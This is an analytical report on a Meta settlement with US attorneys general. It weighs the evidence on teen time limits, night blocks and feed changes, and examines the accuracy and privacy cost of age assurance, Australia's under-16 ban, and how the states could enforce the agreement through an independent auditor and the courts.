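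The midnight block should still help the smaller group who stay on Instagram until two or three in the morning. The 10 p.m. block in the second stage would affect far more teenagers and is much closer to what the British families tried. Moving the block to 10 p.m. would probably help sleep more than halving the daily limit.

In a Pew survey from autumn 2024, 45% of teenagers said social media hurt the amount of sleep they got, while 19% said it hurt their mental health.

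### The plain feed

The best evidence on feeds comes from adults. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users either kept their usual personalised feed or were switched to one with the newest posts first. Over three months, Facebook users with the personalised feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%. The chronological feed therefore cut time by about 21% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram.

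Those are large effects for a change that doesn't block anyone from using the apps, and they fit Adam Mosseri's account of people gradually using the feed less when Instagram tested it. But the study was about politics and does not show whether anyone felt better. The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on both apps. Instagram has also changed since 2020, when Reels was a few months old. Teenagers now get much more video from strangers, which the plain feed removes, so the effect on them could be larger.

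But the researchers imposed the feed, and Meta only has to offer it. In an earlier Ofcom trial on a mock video platform, 24% of adults chose to see less sensitive content when neither option was preselected, compared with 15% when the option to see everything was preselected. If a quarter of teenagers chose the plain feed and it cut their Instagram time by 11%, teenagers' total time on Instagram would fall by less than 3%. A parent who makes the plain feed the default could do much more for one child.

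### Likes and notifications

In *Getting Fewer "Likes" Than Others on Social Media Elicits Emotional Distress Among Victimized Adolescents* (2020), Lee, Jamieson and colleagues had 613 American teenagers take part in a staged online exchange and arranged for some to get fewer likes than everyone else. Those teenagers felt more rejected and had more negative thoughts about themselves, which shows why like counts might hurt. The effect was brief, and the experiment made the ranking hard to miss.

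Meta's own test, a project called Daisy that hid like counts from some Instagram users, was closer to the settlement's rule. "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures", employees wrote in a leaked 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, which the *Wall Street Journal* published. The following year, Meta gave users the option to hide likes. Meta earns money from engagement, so it isn't the ideal judge of such a test, but its staff reported the null result privately, about a feature they expected to please parents and the press.

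Hiding likes by default will therefore probably not change teenagers' mood much on average. It could still spare some of them short periods of low mood, and teenagers lose little by it.

There is better evidence that muting notifications can improve how people feel than that it reduces phone use. Fitz and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, had 237 adults in India receive notifications as usual, in batches, or not at all for two weeks. Those who got them in three daily batches felt more attentive and were in a better mood, while those who got none felt more anxious and worried about missing something. Dekker and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Buzz*, asked people to turn notifications off for a week and found that they checked their phones just as often and used them for just as long.

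Meta's rule for school hours still allows alerts for direct messages, which should avoid the anxiety, but those are the alerts teenagers most want to answer. In the Common Sense Media report, the typical participant got 237 notifications a day from all apps, about a quarter of them during school, so muting one or two apps removes only some of them.

Even full phone bans at school have had mixed results. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools with strict or permissive phone rules. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less during school hours, but not over the whole day, and their wellbeing was no better. In a study of 91 English schools, Beland and Murphy (2016) found that exam results rose after phone bans, mostly among low achievers. Muting notifications is a far weaker measure than a ban, so any effect of Meta's rule on grades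 is likely to be too small to notice.

### What happens when people use social media less

The largest experiment on reduced use covers the same two apps as the settlement. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off the app before the 2020 election. Some stayed off for six weeks, and the control group for only one. The researchers then asked how often participants had felt happy, anxious or depressed.

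Six weeks off Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another), and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram effect would move someone in the middle of the group past fewer than 2% of the others. It came mostly from women under 25, the participants closest in age to the teenagers the settlement covers, although the researchers treated that finding as exploratory.

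The participants gave up the whole app. A teenager who goes from three hours a day to two makes a much smaller change, which is a reason to expect an even smaller benefit. But everyone in the experiment was an adult, the weeks before an election are an unusual time to measure mood, and people who barely used Instagram had little to gain by leaving.

Smaller trials have found larger effects, especially among people who were already struggling. In 2018, Melissa Hunt and colleagues limited 143 undergraduates to ten minutes a day on each of three apps. After three weeks, loneliness had fallen, and so had depression among students who started with high depression scores. Two later trials by the same group, with limits of 30 minutes and one hour, also found that depression fell among the most depressed students. However, Dolan points out that students in the 2018 and 2021 trials had averaged only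 about an hour a day before the limits.

Davis and Goldfield (2024) ran the trial most relevant to heavy users. They recruited 220 Canadians aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and used social media for at least two hours a day, and asked half to limit their use to one hour a day for three weeks. That group's use fell to about 78 minutes a day. Their depression and anxiety fell more than the control group's, and their sleep improved. If the settlement improves anyone's mood, it will probably be that of teenagers who also use social media heavily and have symptoms of anxiety or depression.

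*Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* (Schmidt-Persson et al., 2024), a trial that did study children, found a much larger effect than Allcott's. It included 89 Danish families with 181 children, and half the families cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week per person for two weeks. The children's emotional and behavioural problems fell by about half a standard deviation. But most of the children were too young for Instagram, and the limit covered all screens and applied to parents too. The parents also did the scoring, and after giving up screen time for their children's sake, they may well have been inclined to see an improvement.

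That difficulty affects nearly all of this research, because people can't cut back without knowing it. Many have also heard that social media is bad for them, so they may report feeling better because they expect to.

Reviews that pool the trials disagree. Dolan reports that a 2025 analysis of 32 randomised trials found a modest average improvement in wellbeing, with results that varied by outcome. Christopher Ferguson (2024), a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that he had combined trials of several weeks with trials of a day or two, when people may feel worse because they miss their apps. The British interviews offer some support for this objection, since teenagers in all three of Savanta's groups described feeling frustrated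 at first and calmer after about a week.

### The dispute over social media and mental health

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of the view that social media does great harm. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in a review for *Nature* that researchers have looked for effects that large for years and have mostly found no associations, or small and mixed ones. She also thinks teenagers may use social media more because they are already troubled.

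Researchers disagree partly about which teenagers and technologies to group together. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their wellbeing. Haidt and his co-author Jean Twenge replied that this combines boys with girls and television with Instagram. For girls and social media alone, they find correlations of around 0.2, which would explain about 4% of the differences. That is ten times as much, but it leaves almost all of the variation in girls' wellbeing unexplained, and a correlation doesn't show what would happen if a girl cut back.

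Two studies provide better evidence about cause and effect. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed 11,876 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This counts against Odgers's suggestion of reverse causation, at least at those ages, though something else in the child's life could still have caused both. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. These were college students using a website without Reels or an infinite feed, so the study is better evidence that social media can cause harm than of how much harm Instagram causes now.

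Researchers also disagree about what an experiment on one person can show. Haidt argues that teenagers are in a collective trap, because a girl who quits Instagram by herself loses touch with her friends but would lose much less if they all quit together. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found signs of this among American university students. The average student wanted $47 to give up Instagram for four weeks while others kept it, but would have paid $10 for everyone at their university to give it up, including themselves.

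If that is right, trials that restrict one person at a time understate the effect of a rule for everyone. Savanta makes the same point about its own study, in which teenagers felt left out of plans their friends were making on Snapchat. They also said they would accept restrictions more readily if they applied to everyone. The settlement restricts most American teenagers at once, but it leaves them up to two hours a day and all their messages. It therefore cuts them off less than the trials did, but it also leaves them in the trap.

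The restrictions could also take away useful parts of social media. One 14-year-old in the British study said that watching funny videos on TikTok helped when they were upset, and others used social media for revision. Teenagers who rely on strangers online for support may have nowhere else to get it. Even if the average effect is near zero, some teenagers may gain while others lose.

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population, though it recognised that some adolescents were harmed. That conclusion still seems about right for mood. Later evidence has made a small average harm more likely, and a larger harm to distressed or very heavy users even more likely, but it has not shown that Instagram explains most of the rise in teenage depression.

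Knowing what caused that rise would not settle whether the limits help. Even if Haidt is right that social media did most of the damage, a limit that doesn't affect 85% or more of users on an ordinary day would repair little of it. If Odgers is right, a 15-year-old who stops scrolling at midnight will still get more sleep. The time limits also do nothing about the age at which children start using social media. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that this age, along with parents and schools, may be as important as restricting access.

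### Data that could settle it

The most useful trial for judging the second-stage limits is Britain's IRL Trial, run by the Born in Bradford research programme with the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben. It plans to recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. Half will get an app that allows an hour of social media a day and none between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. The trial restricts whole year groups within schools, so most of a pupil's friends face the same limit. It measures sleep and anxiety as well as use, and the researchers expect results in 2027. Britain may later provide a larger test, since its government has announced social media curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to a press release listed by the Science Media Centre.

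Meta could run an even better trial on its own apps. The limits are due by 27 February 2027, but the company is free to switch them on a month or two earlier for a random selection of teenagers and compare that group with the rest before everyone gets the limits.

Such a trial would have to study heavy users separately. Suppose the daily limit affects one teenager in ten and improves their mood by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a good result. Averaged over everyone, the improvement is only 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 39,000 teenagers in each group. If they enrolled only those who regularly exceed two hours, they would need about 400 in each group, but outside researchers lack Meta's information about who those teenagers are.

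Even without an experiment, researchers can learn something from who gets the limits and when. They could compare teenagers in Georgia, which signed, with those in neighboring Florida, which did not, unless Meta applies the limits there too. They could also compare users just before and just after they turn 18, when the lock ends overnight. Turning 18 changes other things too, but researchers could check for those effects by looking at people who turned 18 before 2027. Both comparisons would require Meta's usage records and outside data on sleep, mood and school results, because time spent on the app can't show whether a teenager is better off.

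Meta has promised some of this data. According to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, Meta says the settlement will set up an independent foundation for social media research and that the company will give it data from users who consent. Requiring consent is right for data about minors, but it could skew the results if the teenagers who scroll until 3 a.m. are the least likely to agree. The foundation would at least need totals for all users, including how many teenagers hit the limit, how many parents lifted it, and how much time heavy users spent on the apps before and after it took effect.

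The independent auditor should see many of these figures anyway. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on safety at technology companies, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public probably won't see them.

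## Whether Meta can tell who is under 18, and what the checking costs in privacy

The time limits don't help a 15-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult. Meta can probably recognise most teenagers because it already knows so much about its users, but the agreement would let it miss several hundred thousand teenagers. To find minors, Meta also has to assess the age of every adult on the apps, and no rule limits how many adults it may wrongly treat as teenagers.

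### Who gets checked, and when

Facebook and Instagram have long accepted the age that most users give. In early 2025 they ran face scans only on users who tried to change their stated age, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication on identity technology. The agreement replaces this with age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Section II.A, which EFF quotes, gives Meta until 27 August 2027 to apply at least one such method to every user in the settling states. Meta must then remove the accounts of children under 13 and apply the limits for teenagers to users aged 13 to 17, while adults' accounts stay the same.

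New users get protective default settings until Meta has assessed them. If Meta hasn't done so after 14 days, it must treat them as teen users unless they said they were 18 or over, in which case they get a separate set of protections. EFF writes that these self-declared adults will also become teen users, but this seems to overlook the exception in the clause it quotes.

It is less clear what happens to existing users who refuse an age check. EFF expects Meta to treat them as teenagers, but suggests that Meta may not need to ask many existing users for a check. A Facebook account opened more than 18 years ago almost certainly belongs to an adult, as does an account whose owner is married to someone whose age has been proven.

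Meta must also consider age signals from Apple's and Google's operating systems and app stores, which gives it some of what it has been asking lawmakers for. It must keep monitoring users after the first assessment. If the behavior of someone assessed as an adult suggests a teenager who cheated the check, Meta must ask for another check and treat the user as a teen if they decline.

The time limits are due in February 2027, six months before the deadline for these checks. During those six months, a 15-year-old who gave a false birthday may avoid the limits unless Meta's existing models have already detected it.

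### How the checks work

For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software looks for signs of forgery and reads the date of birth, and the user often must also take a selfie to show the document is theirs. The check works as well for a 17-year-old as for a 50-year-old, but it reveals the person's name and sometimes their address. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says the settlement will not require users to submit government identification. A document may still be the quickest way for some adults whom Meta has mistaken for minors to prove their age.

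Face-based estimation needs only a selfie. Developers train a neural network on photographs of people whose ages they know, and it learns to estimate a person's age from a new photograph. It can do this without identifying the person. But faces mature at different rates, so two 17-year-olds can easily look several years apart.

Behavioural prediction estimates users' ages without requiring them to submit anything. Meta trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it is fairly sure of, then applies it to everyone else. Useful clues might include a "happy 14th" under a photo or a list of friends who are nearly all at the same school. Fortune reports that Meta combines text and interactions with visual cues from users' pictures, and that the company says this visual analysis does not identify the person. The model has little data when an account is new or its owner only watches videos.

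Meta can buy face scans and document checks from companies such as Yoti and Persona. It already predicts the ages of Instagram users worldwide with its own system.

### How many teenagers Meta may miss

The agreement limits how often age checks may wrongly classify 13- to 17-year-olds as 18 or over. Starting one year after the effective date, an outside tool may misclassify at most 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. For Meta's own methods, the limits are 14% for the older group and 7% for the younger after one year, falling to 10% and 5% after two.

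The table shows these percentages as the number of teenagers per 100,000 in each age group who could pass as adults. The last row assumes equal numbers at each age from 13 to 17.

| Age group | Outside tools | Meta's own methods, after one year | Meta's own methods, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| 13 to 15 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| 13 to 17 together | 5,800 | 9,800 | 7,000 |

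If Meta relied on its own methods and only just met the ceilings, about a million of the settling states' roughly 10.5 million teenage Instagram users could pass as adults in 2027, and about 735,000 in 2028. With outside tools alone, the number would be around 610,000.

Meta can't get the looser ceilings by copying an outside product. If it builds a face scanner that works the same way as one on the market, the agreement treats that scanner as an outside tool.

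The ceilings apply to each method separately, so the combined error could be larger. Suppose Meta's model wrongly classifies 10,000 out of 100,000 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and half of the other 90,000 then ask for a face scan to get the limits lifted. If the scan also wrongly passes 10%, another 4,500 pass as adults. Both methods meet their ceilings, but 14.5% of the teenagers have passed as adults. If Meta instead required suspicious users to pass both checks, and the errors were independent, only 1% of the teenagers would pass as adults.

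Retries also make the check easier to pass. A teenager with a 10% chance of passing each scan would have a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries, and 65% in ten, if the tries were independent. In practice the chance rises more slowly because each scan is of the same face, though better lighting or make-up could help. The agreement therefore requires Meta to limit the number of attempts.

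The ceilings also exclude "method circumvention", so a 16-year-old who uses an older brother's face or driving licence for the check does not count as an error. IAPP contrasts this with New York's rules, which count inconclusive results as errors and separately require platforms to detect circumvention with 98% accuracy. A Utah law that a court has blocked would require overall accuracy of 95%.

The error rate of a behavioural model is also hard to measure. Meta needs a test group whose true ages it knows, and the easiest teenagers to find are those who gave their real birthdays. A 15-year-old who has claimed to be 22 since joining, and follows accounts to match, is much harder to classify. If the annual tests the agreement requires include too few teenagers like that, Meta could meet the ceilings in the tests while missing many of the teenagers the checks are supposed to find.

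### No ceiling for adults

No similar ceiling protects adults whom Meta classifies as minors. They can appeal, and Meta must make the appeal easy to find, decide it in a "timely manner" and give a reason, but the appeals clause sets no deadline in days.

A small error rate could affect a lot of people, because the apps have many more adult users than teenage ones. About seven in ten American adults use Facebook, so the two apps probably have around 150 million adult users in the places that signed. If Meta wrongly classed 5% of them as minors, 7.5 million adults would be locked out at midnight. If its errors matched the ceilings for outside tools, Meta would correctly class about 9.9 million teenagers on Instagram as minors. More than four in ten of the people subject to the teenage limits would then be adults.

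That is close to a worst case, because most errors will involve people just over 18. Meta is unlikely to mistake a 50-year-old with grandchildren in her photos for a teenager. If the 5% error rate applied only to the roughly 20 million users aged 18 to 24, Meta would misclassify about a million of them as minors.

Meta has a commercial reason to avoid restricting adults by mistake, since they would see fewer ads. But the agreement penalises the company only for missing teenagers, and the easiest way to stay under the ceilings for those errors is to treat users as minors when their age is in doubt.

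### What tests of face scans show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimation software that developers submit. According to Regula, a company that sells identity checks, NIST measures how far the estimates are from people's true ages, how many minors pass an age limit, and how many adults the software wrongly challenges. In a 2024 study of six such algorithms, NIST found that performance varied widely and that there was "room for improvement across the board".

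The software has improved since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and the differences between demographic groups are falling among the newest algorithms. In NIST's 15 May 2026 results for a test called Challenge 25, the best algorithm wrongly passed 1.7% of minors, plus or minus one percentage point.

The 1.7% rate is well below Meta's ceilings, but Challenge 25 is an easier test than telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. It follows the practice of shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, so a minor has to look at least 25, seven years over the legal age, to pass. Many adults under 25 also fail and have to prove their age in another way.

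A rough model shows how much the cutoff matters. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve around a person's true age *a*, with a standard deviation of *σ* years. The chance that the software puts that person above a cutoff of *c* years is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c-a}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the minors in NIST's test were spread evenly from 14 to 17, a pass rate of 1.7% implies that *σ* is about four years. The table applies that figure to three possible cutoffs.

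| Cutoff | 16- to 17-year-olds passed as adults | 13- to 15-year-olds passed as adults | 18- to 24-year-olds classed as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| 23 | 7% | 2% | 63% |
| 25 | 2% | 0.5% | 78% |

With a cutoff of 18, the scan would far exceed both ceilings. With a cutoff of 23, it would stay within them, but nearly two-thirds of young adults would fail. Selfies taken with an app's guidance may give better results than NIST's photographs. But even if *σ* were only two years, Meta would need a cutoff of about 20, and around three in ten 18- to 24-year-olds would fail.

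Face scans alone are therefore a poor way to meet the targets. They could work well as a second step, after Meta's own model has cleared most adults and left only the doubtful cases. A 19-year-old who then failed the scan could show a document proving their age or accept the teenage limits.

### Finding children under 13

Meta must also find users under 13, using a separate prediction model that the agreement calls the U13 Age Model. Fortune reports that when Meta removes a child's account, it will also check the ages of the child's friends.

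Checking the friends of removed children should make the model much more useful. Suppose it flags 90% of the under-13s it examines and mistakenly flags 2% of everyone else. In a group of 100,000 accounts where 2,000 belong to children under 13, it would flag 1,800 of those children and 1,960 older users, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Among 1,000 friends of a removed child, of whom 300 are also under 13, it would flag 270 children and only 14 older users. Mistaken flags matter because a 14-year-old whom Meta takes for 12 could lose the whole account, not just some hours on it.

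To train the model, Meta needs examples of accounts it knows belong to young children. Keeping that data without a parent's consent could violate COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, so the agreement lets Meta keep data from under-13s to develop, train and test the model. As ComplexDiscovery points out, the attorneys general also released their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for the model.

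The states once wanted a court to make Meta delete children's data, but they agreed to let it keep some to build a new model. This is defensible, since nobody can train software to recognise 11-year-olds without data on how 11-year-olds use the apps. Meta may not use the data for advertising, marketing or improving its recommendations, and must give any personal information in it the company's strongest protection.

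But the permission has no fixed end date. Meta can keep the children's data for as long as it needs the data for the model, which could be most of the agreement's ten years. The release doesn't bind the Federal Trade Commission, which could object if it decided that keeping the data violated COPPA.

### Australia's first year

Australia provides the best evidence of what happens when platforms have to find minors among their existing users. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms there have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. They removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days and blocked more than 300,000 others by early March, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

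These totals are a poor measure of how many children left, because many had several accounts and some accounts were inactive. Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance regulator a step closer to stronger investigatory powers* reports that one advocacy group called the government's use of the 4.7 million figure "a flat-out lie". eSafety acknowledges that the figure counts accounts, not users.

A study that follows more than 4,000 children and their parents gives a better measure. eSafety reports that the share of children with an account fell from 52.4% before the ban to 42.1% three months into it, while the share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. An earlier survey of 898 parents found a larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%. The surveys covered slightly different ages, but parents may also have been unaware of some accounts.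 By the three-month point, one in three parents of children who used social media did not know about it, up from one in four.

About half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had never checked their age, according to eSafety's *Early days, early insights*. Others had an account that already listed them as 16 or over, or got a wrong result from an age check. Few said they had used a VPN (a service that hides a user's location), someone else's identification or a parent's help.

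This is fairly good news for the settlement, because it requires Meta to assess every user, not just those it has reason to suspect. But Australia's low rate of evasion would probably rise with better checks, since a child has no reason to borrow a cousin's passport until someone asks for one. American teenagers may try less hard than Australians to avoid the checks, because a 16-year-old whom Meta identifies loses some hours on Instagram but keeps the account.

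Where Australian platforms did check, they often did it badly. At least one invited children who had already said they were under 16 to take a test that could raise their recorded age. Some allowed ten or more attempts at the same test, although good practice is no more than five. Others blocked children who entered a birth date that made them under 16, but let them try again with an earlier date after a few hours. Behavioural models sometimes took months to flag an account with high confidence. Some platforms demanded proof, such as a lawyer's letter, from parents who reported their own children.

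Before the ban, a trial sponsored by the Australian government found face scans effective for estimating the age of people well above or below an age limit. As NIST's results suggest, the scans make more errors close to the limit, and eSafety criticised platforms that used them on 14- and 15-year-olds. Critics later found faulty citations in the trial's report, and *The Guardian* traced four of them to ChatGPT. The organisation that ran the trial said only three were in question and had harmless explanations. The dispute is about the references, and other evidence supports the finding on face scans.

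AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a survey by the research company Pureprofile, in which 31% of children had undergone a face scan. Close to half of them said the scan had estimated their age as over 16. That is far above the 10% that Meta's tools may get wrong for 16- and 17-year-olds, the group nearest its own cutoff. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the survey results were self-reported and some children had probably tried more than once. Still, Meta will need a stricter cutoff, a firm limit on retries or a second kind of evidence to do much better.

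In Australia, eSafety received some complaints from people aged 16 or over who had lost access, but found no sign of a widespread problem. That may be partly because the platforms checked so few users. A company that assesses everyone will wrongly lock out more people.

Meta had deactivated 750,000 accounts in Australia by August 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s eSafety boss seeks easier access to documents*. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports that on 6 December the company put the total at 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts. The total more than doubled in about four months, so Meta could probably have found many of these children sooner, though some of the later removals may involve new accounts. The company credits "proactive AI enforcement", easier reporting for parents and better blocks on repeat sign-ups.

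Australia also increased the pressure on Meta during that time. It doubled its maximum fine to A$109.2 million, and in October its communications minister said she expected the regulator, eSafety, to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to court, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. To win, eSafety must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, whereas the American states can point to numerical ceilings.

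Apple offers apps a signal giving the age range linked to a user's device, and some platforms in Australia use it. eSafety noted that other platforms had not adopted such signals despite arguing for years that app stores should do more to check ages. It did not name the platforms, but Meta has made that argument and told an Australian Senate committee in August that it was still testing Apple's signal. The settlement requires Meta to consider these signals, but the clause lets Meta decide how much weight to give them.

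### What the checking costs in privacy

EFF's main objection is that Meta has to assess everyone to find the minority who are under 18. Adults give up some anonymity and get no new privacy protection in return. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, welcomed the new tools for families but warned that the settlement would "subject all users to invasive age assurance", Fortune reports.

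How invasive an age check is depends on the method. Meta will probably estimate the age of a 45-year-old who joined Facebook in 2009 from data it already uses to choose advertisements, and she may never notice. Meta knows little about new users, so a 19-year-old opening his first Instagram account may have to either scan his face or put up with restrictions. Someone who uses a pseudonym to hide from a violent former partner has good reason to refuse a scan even if the company promises to delete it.

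The states addressed the privacy concern by limiting how Meta and its vendors handle data from age checks. The companies must encrypt the data, keep it only as long as they need it to determine the user's age, and then immediately queue it for deletion. To detect cheating, Meta may keep some technical records of which method a user went through, but only in the least detailed form that works, and it can't use them for anything else unless the law requires it.

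EFF is mostly right that these rules have several holes. Meta must delete the data within a "reasonable period of time", which the clause doesn't define. Meta can keep the technical records for longer than the 90 days EFF describes, because the 90 days start only when Meta no longer needs them, which could be years later. Meta can also keep the result itself, such as "teen" or "adult", because these limits don't apply to it.

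A larger gap in the rule is that Meta must delete information it collects itself only if it gathered it "for the sole purpose of conducting age assurance". That covers a selfie taken for a face scan, but not the posts, friendships and viewing habits used to predict age from behaviour, because Meta also collects those for its ordinary business. The strictest privacy rule therefore barely applies to the method Meta is likely to use on the most people. The agreement also gives Meta a new reason to keep analysing this material, since it requires Meta to monitor supposed adults for signs that they are teenagers.

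Deletion matters most for documents and face scans, which can do lasting harm if they leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age-related appeals. Meta will also have to handle appeals. Prompt deletion should leave few images for a hacker to steal, but Meta could accumulate a large collection if it interprets "reasonable period" as allowing long delays.

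Under the exception for legal requirements, a court could still order Meta to hand over records it has kept, including for the state investigations that EFF fears. The quickest way to reduce that risk would be to replace "reasonable period" with a fixed number of days. The parties could make this change when they discuss the data rules, as they have agreed to do, although the clause is intended for letting Meta use more data if that would make its age checks more accurate.

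## Whether the states can hold Meta to the agreement

The states can probably make Meta keep its simplest promises, such as locking the apps at midnight, because Meta's records will show whether it has complied and a judge can order it to. Vaguer promises will be harder to enforce, and so will every promise once the outside audits stop after five years.

### What the auditor can do

The independent auditor is responsible for most of the checking. Swift (2026) reports in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key part of the settlement, though none of them think the arrangement is perfect.

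Meta pays the auditor, but both sides have to approve the choice. The auditor reports to the State Committee, a bipartisan group of up to six attorney general offices that acts for the settling states. According to JURIST, the auditor has access to Meta's relevant data, systems, records and staff, except for legally privileged material. Its full yearly report stays confidential, but the public gets a summary.

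The auditor can raise concerns with the attorneys general at any time, without going through Meta. The states can also use the auditor's reports as evidence in court. Without those reports, they would have to get documents from Meta through a lawsuit, as they spent years doing before the Oakland trial.

The auditor and the committee will regularly assess whether Meta has introduced the new features and how well they work, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. If the auditor finds a violation, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations do not bind the company. For example, if the auditor concluded that teenagers ignore the 15-minute notices and recommended a stronger prompt, Meta could refuse. The states would then have little basis for going to court as long as the notices appeared on time.

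Meta could also use legal privilege to withhold some of what the auditor needs. A company can usually keep its lawyers' advice secret, so staff may be tempted to copy in a lawyer to keep a discussion private. In October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Judge Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege at the hearing where she approved the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Privilege matters less for the time limits, because a record of when teenagers used Instagram isn't legal advice.

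The auditor's pay is a more familiar problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment on it with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant normally chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned an auditor at random, paid it a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of its measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

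Meta's auditor falls between the two systems, since the states have a say in choosing the auditor but Meta pays for it. The states could move closer to the better system by having their own experts repeat a sample of the auditor's tests each year.

The agreement lasts ten years, but the audits cover only five. If the rivals never adopt the stricter limits, this gap matters less for the daily limit and the night block, because Meta can drop both after five years. If the rivals do join, Meta must keep the stricter versions for ten years, about half of that time without audits. The age checks will also outlast the audits, although Meta must still test them annually.

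### A night block that fails

Suppose that in March 2027 a software fault leaves the night block off on teenagers' second accounts. When her main Instagram account locks at midnight, a 16-year-old in Ohio switches to her second account and scrolls until 2 a.m.

The states would have to find out how Meta classified the second account before they could accuse the company of breaking the agreement. If Meta listed the account as a teenager's, the block should have applied and Meta has broken the agreement. If Meta mistook the owner for an adult, the failure is an error in the age check, and the agreement allows a certain number of those.

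The girl has no reason to report the fault. Her parents might notice, since Meta has promised to tell supervising parents when a teenager links a secondary account, but few parents have used supervision in the past. An employee might warn the states. The auditor has the best chance of finding the fault, because it can ask Meta for the number of accounts listed as belonging to teenagers that were used to scroll between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's permission, which should be close to zero.

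The auditor could then report the fault to the attorneys general that week or put it in its yearly report. Meta would have to submit a corrective plan. If the plan didn't solve the problem, the states would send Meta a written notice and try to resolve the dispute before going to court. Any single state can act faster if it believes public health or safety is at risk. Ohio could plausibly use that exception for a fault that kept hundreds of thousands of teenagers up at night, but less plausibly for one that affected a few dozen.

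The table shows a quick case, in which Meta admits the fault, and a slow one, in which Meta argues that the block has to cover only a teenager's main account. The times between steps are illustrative assumptions, not deadlines from the agreement.

| Step | Meta admits the fault | Meta disputes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The fault begins | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| The auditor tells the states | April 2027 | March 2028, in its yearly report |
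| Meta submits a corrective plan | May 2027 | May 2028, but without changing second accounts |
| Talks after the written notice fail | Not needed | July 2028 |
| The court rules | Not needed | August 2029 |

In the slow case, the girl is an adult by the time the states win. Meta would probably not fight for two years over a software fault, which is cheap to fix and embarrassing to defend. It has more reason to fight when a strict reading of the agreement would lead teenagers to spend much less time on its platforms.

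Her parents could not speed this up by suing Meta over the violation themselves, so they would have to persuade Ohio's attorney general to act.

Ohio would take the dispute to Gonzalez Rogers, but a state outside the federal case would go to the court that entered its judgment. If all 22 of those signatories use separate courts, 23 courts could interpret the same clauses. If Meta won an argument about the night block in Tennessee but lost it in Massachusetts, it would have to run two versions of the block or apply the stricter one everywhere.

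### What a judge can do

A company that disobeys a court's judgment can be held in contempt. The judge can then fine it for every day it fails to comply, make it compensate the other side, or add new requirements. In the Ninth Circuit, the states would need clear and convincing evidence that Meta had violated a specific and definite order. Meta could defend itself by showing that it had substantially complied, or had followed a reasonable interpretation of the order in good faith.

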